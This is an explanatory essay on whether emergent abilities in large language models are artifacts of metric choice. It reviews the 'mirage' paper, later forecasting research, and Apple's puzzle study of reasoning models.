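This explains a jump on a single question. A whole test will jump only if the correct option overtakes the wrong ones on many questions at about the same model size, and the choice of metric does not explain why that would happen. Something like this did happen on the three multiple-choice tasks that Wei and colleagues examined. The average log-probabilities of right and wrong options separated at a certain size, and accuracy rose there. On the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve also bent at the size where the score began to rise sharply. These samples are small, and one of the multiple-choice tasks has only 32 questions, but they are a reason to doubt that scoring created the whole effect.

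Wei and colleagues had also tried metrics that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. These included BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that both can fall steeply when the error rate per token rises only slightly. BLEU, for instance, multiplies its match rates for phrases of one to four words, so an answer with no matching four-word phrase can score zero even if all its words are right. A jump under BLEU is therefore little evidence of a jump in the model. Wei and colleagues also used a third partial-credit metric, BLEURT, which Schaeffer and colleagues did not analyze in this way.

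### Too few questions and too few models

All-or-nothing scoring also makes small success rates hard to detect. A model that solves one problem in a thousand has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 problems, and the researcher may conclude that it cannot do the task. On a test of 10,000 problems, it will solve about ten. Schaeffer and colleagues compare this to estimating how often a coin lands heads. After one flip the estimate can only be 0% or 100%, and after two it can also be 50%.

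This matters a lot for small tests like the one with 32 questions, where each answer is worth about three percentage points. It matters less for GPT-3's arithmetic, because 2,000 problems are enough to detect success rates well below 1%. The problem there is more with how the scores are displayed. On a graph that runs from 0% to 100%, scores of 0.1% and 1% both look like zero, although the second is ten times as high.

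Gaps between model sizes can also make an improvement look sudden. In the GPT-3 family, accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion, a thirteenfold increase in size. The family has no models between those sizes, so the results cannot show whether accuracy rose suddenly or gradually.

### GPT-3's arithmetic, scored again

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the GPT-3 family, which had produced the most famous examples of sudden abilities. They used the four models that OpenAI offered the public in March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt.

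They then graded the same outputs in two ways. Accuracy gave credit only for a completely correct answer. Token edit distance counted how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. If each digit is a token, writing 9,134 instead of 9,124 is one error. For answers of four or five digits, the models seemed to gain the ability suddenly under accuracy but improved gradually under token edit distance. Because the outputs were identical, only the scoring can account for the difference.

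The explanation's prediction about answer length also held approximately. With each added digit, from one to five, accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor and edit distance grew by a roughly constant amount.

The researchers also generated more problems so that they could measure very low success rates. Every model, even the smallest, did better than chance on both tasks, which suggests that the small models were better than their original scores had indicated. The paper disputes the sudden jump in ability, but it doesn't dispute the ability itself. The largest GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers most of the time.

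The experiment is convincing about the effect of scoring. It is weaker evidence that improvement was smooth throughout, because it used only four models and the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest. A sudden change between those two sizes would not have shown up under either metric.

### BIG-Bench, sorted by metric

Arithmetic was one of many examples. In *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, Wei had listed 67 BIG-Bench tasks as emergent, along with 51 subjects from a large multiple-choice exam and other tasks and prompting methods. Schaeffer and colleagues asked whether the BIG-Bench cases had a metric in common. They reasoned that emergence should appear under any reasonable metric if it were a property of the models, but should cluster under a few metrics if it came from the scoring.

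"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" uses an "emergence score" from earlier work on BIG-Bench. The score is the difference between a model family's highest and lowest results, divided by the size of a typical step from one model to the next. A family with results of 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 gets an emergence score of 4. One with results of 0, 1, 1, 2 and 60 gets 60, because nearly all its improvement comes in one step. Of the 39 preferred metrics for BIG-Bench tasks, at most five showed possible emergence.

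A high emergence score only suggests a jump, so the paper also used Wei's hand-made labels. Under these labels, emergent abilities appeared on four metrics, and two of them, exact match and multiple-choice grading, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. This fits the explanation well, but both are very common ways to score a BIG-Bench task, so they would account for many of the cases even if the metric made no difference. A fair comparison would need the share of non-emergent tasks that also use them, which the paper does not give.

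Changing the metric on the same task is a better test. The researchers could do this for LaMDA because BIG-Bench had published the model's outputs. They picked tasks on which LaMDA seemed to gain an ability suddenly under multiple-choice grading. When they rescored the outputs with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

They could not repeat this for PaLM because its outputs were private. According to Wei's list, 42 of the 67 BIG-Bench tasks first became emergent with a PaLM model, so most of the jumps on that benchmark could not be tested in the most direct way. Neither could the exam results from Gopher and Chinchilla, two private DeepMind model families, or PaLM's success on Word in Context.

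Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that some jumps may be due to chance, since BIG-Bench offers so many combinations of task, metric and model family. They put the total at roughly a million, but the figures they give, at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and 10 families, multiply to about 88,000. That is still enough to produce a few jumps by chance. Chance would not explain the arithmetic results, where similar curves appeared for both GPT-3 and LaMDA.

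### Jumps made to order in image models

In the last set of experiments, the researchers tried to create emergence where nobody had reported it. They chose networks that work with images and invented all-or-nothing metrics for them:

- An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The average error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability to rebuild images suddenly.
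- Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved gradually on single characters. The improvement looked abrupt when they received credit only for getting every character in a short sequence right.
- An older type of image network, trained on handwritten digits, showed the same change when it had to classify a whole set of digits without a mistake.

These experiments show that a metric alone can produce a jump in networks of quite different designs. The evidence on whether this happened in a particular language model comes instead from the GPT-3 and LaMDA results.

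### The paper's conclusion and its disclaimer

The argument establishes that a sudden rise in an all-or-nothing score is not enough to show a sudden change in the model. Direct evidence shows that another reasonable metric removes the jump for GPT-3's arithmetic and some of LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks. Researchers who believe that a model has changed abruptly therefore need to check a finer measure, use enough test questions and, if possible, test more model sizes.

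The paper does not establish that every reported jump has this cause. In the final version, Schaeffer and colleagues write that nothing in it "should be interpreted as claiming that large language models cannot display emergent abilities", only that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages". They also allow that other abilities might genuinely appear abruptly, and that the best metric may depend on what people care about. For example, a sum with one wrong digit is of little use to someone who needs the correct answer.

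Schaeffer and colleagues made a bolder claim in their May 2023 preprint, where they wrote that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". By that December's NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, they had changed this to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". They had already included a form of the disclaimer in the preprint, so they weren't denying that emergence was possible, but "wholly" was an overreach because they had no access to many of the models. The final wording matches the evidence much better. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS.

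The evidence is also stronger on sharpness than on unpredictability. If p follows a known curve, then p^L does too, and in principle a researcher could forecast the jump from smaller models. But the paper's experiments rescored existing models, and none predicted a larger model's score in advance. Such a forecast would need a precise estimate of p, because small errors in p become large errors in p^L. For a ten-token answer, predicting a p of 0.90 gives a score of 35%, but if p turns out to be 0.95, the actual score will be 60%. Wei was not persuaded that the metric argument had disproved emergence. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), later studies found that finer metrics smooth out some jumps but not others.

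## What the metric argument left unsettled, 2023 to 2026

The mirage paper went online on 28 April 2023. Ten days later, Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) published *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article that went much further than the paper. Under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", the writer, Katharine Miller, tells readers not to worry about someone stumbling onto artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Rylan Schaeffer, the paper's lead author, encouraged this reading. He told Miller that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric" and that if AGI emerges, "we should be able to see it coming".

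More than 1,000 people in the technology industry had recently signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in large AI experiments. One of their worries was "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", and Miller presented the paper as a reason to set that worry aside.

The paper's experiments could not support such a conclusion. Schaeffer and colleagues had rescored existing language models on arithmetic and short test questions. To predict AGI this way, researchers would have to know in advance which smooth quantity to track and what level it must reach, and the paper covers neither. Miller also wrote that 25 of 29 metrics showed continuous, linear growth in ability. The analysis had found only that scores did not jump under most metrics, which is also true of scores that stay flat or fluctuate.

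Some journalists were more careful. The Decoder's *AI's most puzzling aspect has just been challenged* included the paper's disclaimer that models might still have emergent abilities. It also noted that the paper had not examined in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. In February 2024 Quanta Magazine wrote that "with a different measuring stick, emergence vanishes", but also quoted scientists who disagreed.

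### When only a complete answer is useful

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), Wei objected that partial credit often measures the wrong thing. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, and any rule for giving partial credit to 37 would be arbitrary. Wei argued that the jump in exact answers is what matters for such tasks.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak made a similar point in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023), using the example of an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. Suppose the athlete's average jump rises by 5 cm a month, and individual jumps have a standard deviation of 5 cm. When the average is 90 cm, the athlete clears the hurdle about 2% of the time. Four months later, when the average is 110 cm, the rate is about 98%. The athlete improves steadily, but someone who only needs the hurdle cleared sees a sudden change.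 Barak adds that much real work, especially reasoning, is like a row of hurdles, because one wrong step can ruin everything that follows.

This objection leaves the mirage paper's explanation standing, since scores can jump without a sudden change in the underlying ability. It does count against the reassurance that people drew from the paper. If a dangerous ability requires 20 correct steps in a row, a smooth rise in the rate of correct steps is little comfort unless someone was measuring that rate and knew what it implied. The reassurance therefore depends on whether AI researchers can measure such rates and use them to predict when an ability will appear.

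### Explaining a jump and predicting one

In 2023, researchers mostly could not predict a large model's task scores from the results of smaller models. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" does not explain which metrics will show a jump or when, so "these abilities are still unpredictable". Jason Wei proposed testing predictability by using the losses and scores of several small models to predict a large model's loss, then converting that loss into a task score. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that this worked for exact-match or multiple-choice scores.

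Barak argued that success on a complex task may be hard to predict from success on its parts, because often nobody knows what the parts are until someone has solved the task. In March 2026, presenters at a Stanford reading group on the mirage paper still wrote in their slides that it was unclear whether many of the abilities people care about are smooth functions of the probability of single tokens.

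The best reply is that some forecasts work. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI predicted how well it would do on part of one programming benchmark, using models trained with about a thousandth of the compute (the number of calculations used in training). But this works for tasks on which small models already do better than chance, because their scores form a rising curve that a forecaster can extend. Scores at the level of guessing don't show whether larger models will improve.

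Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo returned to the problem with six other researchers. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They followed the calculation that turns a model's raw probabilities into a score:

1. Take the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next.
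2. Divide it by the total probability of the listed options, which gives the correct answer's share.
3. Convert the shares into a score. For accuracy, the question counts as right if the correct answer has the largest share.

For each question, the study measured the correlation between training compute and the result of each step across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions at step 1. That share fell to about 40% at step 2 and was lower still for accuracy.

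The problem comes from the wrong options, because multiple-choice accuracy depends on their probabilities as well as that of the correct answer. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 gets the question right if three wrong answers have 0.2 each, but gets it wrong if a single wrong answer has 0.6. The probabilities of right and wrong options also tend to rise together as models grow, since larger models learn what a plausible answer looks like. If the correct answer goes from 0.01 to 0.10 while one wrong answer goes from 0.005 to 0.30, the model becomes ten times as likely to write the correct answer but now picks the wrong one. Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem, because such reversals do not cancel out.

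On a multiple-choice test, a tempting wrong option can make scores fall over several model sizes and then rise sharply, which may also explain some of Wei's most striking examples. All-or-nothing grading of written answers cannot produce that pattern from steady improvement, because the chance of a fully correct answer rises whenever the chance of each correct token does.

The 2024 follow-up also revises the 2023 paper, which had offered the Brier score as a way to reveal smooth and predictable progress on multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that continuous metrics like this one "are insufficient for recovering predictability", because the Brier score also depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options. They suggest forecasting the probability of every option for each question, but leave open whether anyone can do this accurately. The study explains well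 why a smooth and predictable loss does not guarantee a predictable score, though a weak correlation with compute is not itself a failed forecast.

### Tasks that stay flat under smooth metrics too

The mirage explanation implies that a flat stretch in scores should become a slope under a finer metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported tasks where it stayed flat. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, saved copies during training, and tested these on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. They compared the scores with each copy's loss instead of its size. Copies with the same loss did about equally well, even when one model was about 20 times larger than another.

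On eight of the 12 sets, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. Two of these were collections of exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. The other two were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and its Chinese translation. For the exams, Du and colleagues also tried two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. Performance still rose above chance at about the same loss.

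Their treatment of the Brier score replies directly to the mirage paper. In its general form, the score adds up the squared errors on all the options. On a test with four options, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 scores 0 on the quarter of questions where A is correct and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A model that always gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75, half as much, although neither model has learned anything about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

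Du and colleagues then reexamined the four tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had seemed to improve smoothly under the Brier score. By their reading of the published graph, only the largest model did better than guessing. If so, the smaller models had mostly become less overconfident, and the ability still first appeared in the largest one. Du and colleagues had to guess how the mirage paper scaled its scores, so their reading is uncertain, but it weakens what had been the best evidence that the metric causes jumps on multiple-choice tests.

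Du and colleagues overstate their case when they write that they "prove the existence of emergent abilities". They define an ability as emergent if it is absent in models with a higher loss and present in models with a lower one. That definition leaves out suddenness, which was half of what Schaeffer and colleagues had disputed, and in the new data the scores climb gradually after the threshold. Du and colleagues also graded the mathematics problems only on exact final answers, so all-or-nothing scoring could still explain the flat stretch in those scores.

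A defender of the mirage paper could fairly add that loss is predictable, so developers who know the threshold can predict when later models in the same family will cross it. They cannot do this for the first model, because researchers only learn where the threshold is once a model has passed it. The figure of 2.2 is also specific to one mixture of training text and one way of dividing it into tokens.

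### Finetuning as an early warning

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, found a way to get some information out of the flat stretch. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, noticed that if they trained weak models further on examples of a task, scores began to rise at a higher loss than they otherwise would. In other words, the ability appeared in weaker models. More examples moved the starting point further. This suggested a method:

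1. Take saved copies of a small model, all of which do about as well as guessing, and finetune each on different amounts of task data.
2. For each amount of data, D, find the loss E at which scores begin to rise.
3. Fit the curve E = k(log D)^α + C, where k, α and C are constants chosen to match the results.
4. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains. The result is the predicted loss at which a model will show the ability without finetuning.

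Snell and colleagues tested this on the OpenLLaMA models, using only the 3-billion-parameter version to make predictions and the 7- and 13-billion versions to check them. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value on all four tasks. They then removed the most advanced copies of the small model to see how early they could have made the prediction. On MMLU, they could have made it with a model trained on 4.3 times less compute than the first one to show the ability. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, although one prediction between two successful ones narrowly failed, and only 1.9 for the test of common sense and 2.3 for the test of grammar.

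These results show that the flat stretch does contain usable information, as the mirage paper had partly argued, but that researchers could use little of it. Each of Google's PaLM models was about eight times the size of the one before. With the same amount of training text, each also took about eight times as much compute, so a prediction that reached only four times ahead in compute would have fallen short of the next model. Researchers also ran the tests in hindsight, on existing models.

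Snell and colleagues made one real forecast, for a hard programming benchmark called APPS. Meta's largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems. The researchers predicted that the ability would appear at around 325 billion parameters if Meta enlarged the model and kept the same kind of training data. They could not check this because no LLaMA 2 model was that large.

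Snell and colleagues say they do not know why finetuning has this effect. It may bring out an ability the model nearly had, or speed up the learning of a new one. They also found that performance on MMLU and a test of common sense still stayed flat and then rose when they measured the probability of correct answers, which agrees with Du and colleagues.

### Sudden changes inside the network

Some researchers have looked for sudden changes in the networks themselves rather than in their scores. The best-known example is the formation of induction heads, a type of attention head. Attention heads are the components of a transformer that control how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it, which helps the model continue a pattern it has just read. Induction heads form within a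 short period of training, and in-context learning improves at about the same time.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied sudden changes in capability in Pythia, a public family of small models. They used ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with each run starting from different random values. In one task, the model reads a sequence of numbers up to 9, then the same sequence up to 8, and has to continue with 9. The probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of the training, then rose sharply between two consecutive saved copies of the model.

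All-or-nothing scoring cannot have created this jump, because the answer is a single token and Baherwani and colleagues tracked its probability directly. They traced the jump to some attention heads that had spread their attention almost evenly and, at that moment, began to attend to specific tokens. When they put the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the copy from just before it, the earlier copy gained most of the missing performance.

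One good reply is that these jumps happen during training, whereas the 2022 claim about emergence compared finished models of different sizes. But the two kinds of jump are connected. Larger Pythia models learned the task earlier on average, and some of the smaller ones never learned it. A comparison of finished models can therefore show a jump at the smallest size that learns the task before training ends.

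The other reply is that a sudden change in behavior can have a gradual cause. In an experiment Barak describes, a network had to learn whether certain inputs contained an odd or even number of ones. Its error fell abruptly, but the weights on the relevant inputs had already been growing gradually. But the researchers had designed the task and knew which weights to watch, and nobody would know this in advance for a new ability in a large language model. The Pythia experiments used small models and very simple tasks, so they do not establish that complex abilities arrive the same way.

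### The same model trained twice

Most studies of emergence train one model at each size, since large models are expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models to see how much the results depend on chance. In one experiment, transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At each size, the researchers trained 200 models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. At many sizes, the models split into a group that did well and a group that failed, with few in between.

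Variation between training runs can create a jump even if nothing changes suddenly with size. Suppose the chance that a training run succeeds is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four increasing sizes. A developer who trains one model at each size will see the first success at the second size 27% of the time, at the third 38% and at the fourth 23%. The ability will seem to have appeared at a definite size, but repeating the experiment could easily put it at another. Zhao and colleagues found that the most common result jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs rose mostly gradually.

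The two groups also appeared under a continuous metric, the highest loss on any single token of the answer. This counts against the idea that every jump comes from scoring. But the results also make it hard to argue that an ability becomes possible only at the size where it first appears, because some much smaller models had learned to add the longer numbers. There did seem to be a true minimum, since models with a single layer never managed it, however wide they were.

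Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train large models repeatedly, so they took two finished models from Alibaba's Qwen family, reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values 80 times, and trained each version further. When a tenth of the new training data came from MMLU, versions of the smaller model, with half a billion parameters, again split into two groups. One group scored close to zero because it had not learned to answer with one of the listed options. The other scored mostly at or above 25%, the level of guessing. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, consistently learned to choose a listed option. Some jumps on MMLU may therefore reflect learning the test's format more than the knowledge it is meant to measure. Resetting these layers is a rough substitute for training from scratch, and it is still unclear how much luck matters in the largest models.

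### How well researchers can predict abilities in 2026

Forecasts can also fail when performance doesn't jump. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which performance followed a simple curve as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, went up and down, were too noisy to use, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose. Only the last of these patterns resembles emergence, so the result does not mean that 61% of abilities are emergent. The earlier study had also found clearer trends when it averaged over many tasks, which helps developers predict whether a model will be better overall but not how it will do on a particular ability.

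Small differences between experiments also changed the results. On a test of common-sense questions, one study found that scores rose and fell, while another found a clean curve. The two studies differed in details such as model design and the number of answer options. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend, probably because its models were too similar in loss to show one. Lourie, Hu and Cho therefore limit their conclusion to current practice and say that better methods could make prediction more reliable.

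Some of the irregularity comes from poor experiments. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and varied settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much a network changes at each training step. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not find a reliable relationship between size and loss. With 256 combinations, they found an accurate one. This improves forecasts of loss, but predicting abilities from loss is still difficult. They write that well-chosen metrics remove some of the irregularity in task scores but not all of it. They also rely on a finding, which matches Du and colleagues' results, that models trained on the same data and with the same loss have the same abilities, even when nobody could have predicted those abilities.

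Sanmi Koyejo, one of the mirage paper's three authors, is still working on predicting how models will improve. According to Digital Watch's *New Stanford scaling method could make AI training cheaper*, a team led by Koyejo and Sang Truong has adapted methods from standardized exams to make these estimates with far fewer test questions. Cheaper testing makes it easier to measure more models and to detect low success rates, which was one of the mirage paper's main recommendations.

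Researchers who report a jump now often check whether the scoring caused it, but the 2023 paper's broader suggestion that progress becomes predictable under the right metric has held up less well. Developers can often forecast loss, and sometimes scores on tasks that smaller models can already partly do. For abilities that no model has yet shown, Snell and colleagues could predict at most about four times the compute ahead, which is far from enough to foresee AGI.

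## Apple's four puzzles, June 2025

By 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek all offered reasoning models, and skeptical researchers began studying them. In the best-known study, Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used puzzles to investigate whether these models reason in a general way or match patterns from their training. The models solved many of the smaller puzzles, but past a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero.

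### Why the team left mathematics benchmarks

Four of the paper's six authors had already worked on a skeptical study of language models doing school mathematics. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 problems from GSM8K and made 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. Scores fell on the variants, though hardly at all for GPT-4o. They fell by up to 65% when the researchers added an irrelevant remark. One such remark was that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, and OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five. The researchers hypothesized that current language models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning".

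Later tests weakened both results. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the test with new names and numbers on 20 of the original 25 models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The variants also contained larger numbers than the original problems, which explained four of the eight changes. Small drops are hard to detect with 100 original problems, so some of the other 12 models may also have done worse. Some of the remarks meant to be irrelevant could reasonably have affected the answer, and *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports that the effect is "drastically reduced" when the questions containing them are removed.

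For the 2025 study, the team first compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models write much more per attempt, so the team gave both kinds the same total number of tokens. If a reasoning model uses 12,000 tokens on an attempt and an ordinary model uses 1,500, the ordinary model gets eight attempts and succeeds if any is right. The two kinds did about equally well on MATH-500, but reasoning models were ahead on the 2024 AIME and further ahead on the 2025 AIME.

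One possible reason is that the newer exam was harder and rewarded reasoning more. The other is that the older problems had leaked into the training data, which would have helped the ordinary models keep up. People did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which suggests that it was easier, yet the models did worse. That points to leakage but does not prove it. Researchers cannot vary the difficulty of existing exams to find out.

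Puzzles let researchers raise the difficulty without changing the rules, and a program can check every move. Shojaee and colleagues also say that their puzzles avoid the leakage found in established benchmarks. That is doubtful for at least Tower of Hanoi, which is a standard programming exercise. In a trace that the paper reprints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet starts by calling it a "classic problem with a well-known solution algorithm".

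### The rules of the puzzles

In Tower of Hanoi, N disks of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the player moves the other N − 1 disks to the middle peg. The player then moves the largest disk to the third peg and moves the N − 1 disks back on top of it. If M(N) is the number of moves for N disks, then M(N) = 2M(N − 1) + 1. Since M(1) = 1, M(N) = 2^N − 1.

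Checker Jumping starts with a row of N red checkers, an empty space and N blue checkers, and the two colors have to swap sides. A checker can slide forward into the empty space or jump over one checker of the other color into it, but it cannot move backward. Each red checker has to pass each blue one, which takes N² jumps. Each of the 2N checkers has to travel N + 1 places, for a total of 2N(N + 1) places. The jumps cover two places each, or 2N² in total, which leaves 2N slides of one place each. Every solution therefore has N² + 2N moves, or (N + 1)² − 1. A wrong move can make the puzzle unsolvable, because a checker that blocks the others cannot go back.

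| N | Moves in Tower of Hanoi (shortest solution) | Moves in Checker Jumping |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 15 |
| 5 | 31 | 35 |
| 8 | 255 | 80 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 120 |

In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents have to cross a river. The boat holds two people when there are two or three pairs and three people when there are more, and it cannot cross empty. No actor may be with someone else's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. Three pairs need 11 crossings.

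Blocks World is the same kind of task as the Blocksworld problems in PlanBench, but picking up a block and putting it down count as one move. There are also only three places to build a stack, so a player cannot use the simple recipe of first putting all the blocks on the table. The blocks start in two stacks, and the goal is a single stack that alternates between them. With four blocks, for example, A has B on top and C has D on top, and the goal from bottom to top is D, B, C, A. The shortest solution takes seven moves:

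1. Move B onto D.
2. Move A to the empty place.
3. Move B onto A.
4. Move D to the first place, which is now empty.
5. Move B onto D.
6. Move C onto B.
7. Move A onto C.

### How the experiment worked

The team mainly compared models with and without reasoning. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer either way, and DeepSeek's R1 is the reasoning counterpart of V3. The team chose these models because users can read their reasoning traces. OpenAI did not show the traces of o3-mini, so the team could check only its final answers. They also tested a smaller model trained on R1's output.

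Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. Each answer had to list every move, and a simulator carried them out in order. As in PlanBench, one illegal move made the whole answer wrong, but any legal route to the goal counted. The team left out replies that did not follow the required format. With 25 attempts, a model with a true success rate of 50% can easily score 40% or 60%. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but a fall from near 100% to zero is much too large to be chance.

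The prompts for some of the smallest puzzles contained the answer, so a model could score full marks on them by copying. Each prompt included an example to show the required format. The example for Tower of Hanoi was a full solution for three disks, the one for River Crossing was a solution for two pairs, and the one for Checker Jumping was a solution for one checker of each color.

### Three ranges of difficulty

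Shojaee and colleagues divide their results into three ranges of puzzle size. On small puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, reasoning models did clearly better. On large ones, both kinds scored zero. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude with reasoning was nearly perfect with five disks, but with eight or more, almost none of the solutions in its traces were correct. R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of its attempts and never solved the nine-disk one.

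In a review for the Austin ML Journal Club, Shin (2025) objects that the team drew the boundaries between these ranges after seeing how the models scored. This makes the finding about large puzzles partly circular, because a puzzle belongs to the hardest range when every model fails it. The middle range is more informative. Reasoning models solved puzzles there that their ordinary counterparts could not, even with the same number of tokens, so the reasoning traces helped.

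The traces also show that on easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones, which researchers call overthinking. On medium puzzles it usually tried wrong solutions before finding a correct one, and on the hardest it found none. In one example of overthinking, Claude solved Tower of Hanoi with two disks and then repeated the same three-move solution six times. This was partly due to the prompt. Claude wrote that the description of the goal seemed to contain a typing error, and it kept returning to what the description might mean.

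Random token choices were not the main cause of the collapse. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, and one bad choice can ruin a long answer, so the team ran R1 again with the randomness turned off. Its accuracy still collapsed, and it did so sooner in two puzzles, at eight disks instead of nine in Tower of Hanoi and at four blocks instead of 30 in Blocks World. The paper calls the benefit of randomness slight, but the large difference in Blocks World shows that the puzzle size at which a model collapses can depend heavily on a single setting.

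### Shorter traces on harder puzzles

As the puzzles got larger, the reasoning models at first wrote longer traces. Near the size at which accuracy collapsed, the traces got shorter, although the models were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues treat token count as a measure of effort and take the decline as a sign of a fundamental limit on how these models scale up their reasoning.

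The decline is real and odd, but token counts alone cannot explain it. Shin points out that among attempts at the same puzzle size, some failed after few tokens and others after a great many. The models may have given up, tried a shortcut or searched without success, and each would mean something different. An earlier version of the paper described the decline as consistent across all three main reasoning models, but the later wording is "a common pattern across most experiments".

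### Giving the models the algorithm

The team then tested whether the models failed because they could not find a method. For Tower of Hanoi, they added a step-by-step description of the recursive solution to the prompt. For Checker Jumping, they added a procedure that tries each legal move and backtracks from dead ends. Accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising, because following a known method should take much less computation than discovering one.

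Claude probably learned little from the Tower of Hanoi algorithm in the prompt, since it wrote out the same algorithm unprompted in its two-disk trace. A model that already knows the method but makes mistakes in carrying it out would gain nothing from reading it again. Shojaee and colleagues partly agree, since they write that the models are weak at executing a solution as well as finding one. Shin adds that the prompt only told the models they "can" use the algorithm, so it is unclear whether they followed it.

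The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence because it did not test whether a model can carry out a ready-made solution. The procedure does not specify which move to make next, so the model still has to search, and the search may take many more steps than the solution.

### A hundred correct moves in one puzzle, four in another

In Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, Claude often made about 100 correct moves before its first mistake, and sometimes more. In River Crossing with three pairs, it went wrong after about four moves, although the solution takes only 11. The number of moves alone therefore cannot explain why models fail.

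Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs, so the models had probably seen little of it in training. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the puzzles avoid leakage. If familiarity explains the difference between River Crossing and Tower of Hanoi scores, the Tower of Hanoi scores also depend on the training data.

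A simple rule gives every move in Tower of Hanoi, while River Crossing requires the player to find a sequence and check both banks and the boat after each step. Shin notes that River Crossing is also computationally harder, because no known method solves all large versions quickly. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such theory does not apply to small puzzles, and that finding an 11-move solution means searching far fewer possibilities than finding a 255-move one. The second point holds for blind search, but someone who knows the Tower of Hanoi algorithm does not need to search.

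In one River Crossing trace, Claude failed a puzzle with two pairs that needed only five crossings, so the failure was not due to length. Claude rejected legal moves three times because it wrongly thought they broke the rule about agents. One of the positions it rejected comes from the prompt's example solution. It then accepted a crossing that did break the rule and declared its answer correct. A single trace cannot show how common such mistakes were, but in this one Claude clearly failed to apply a stated rule.

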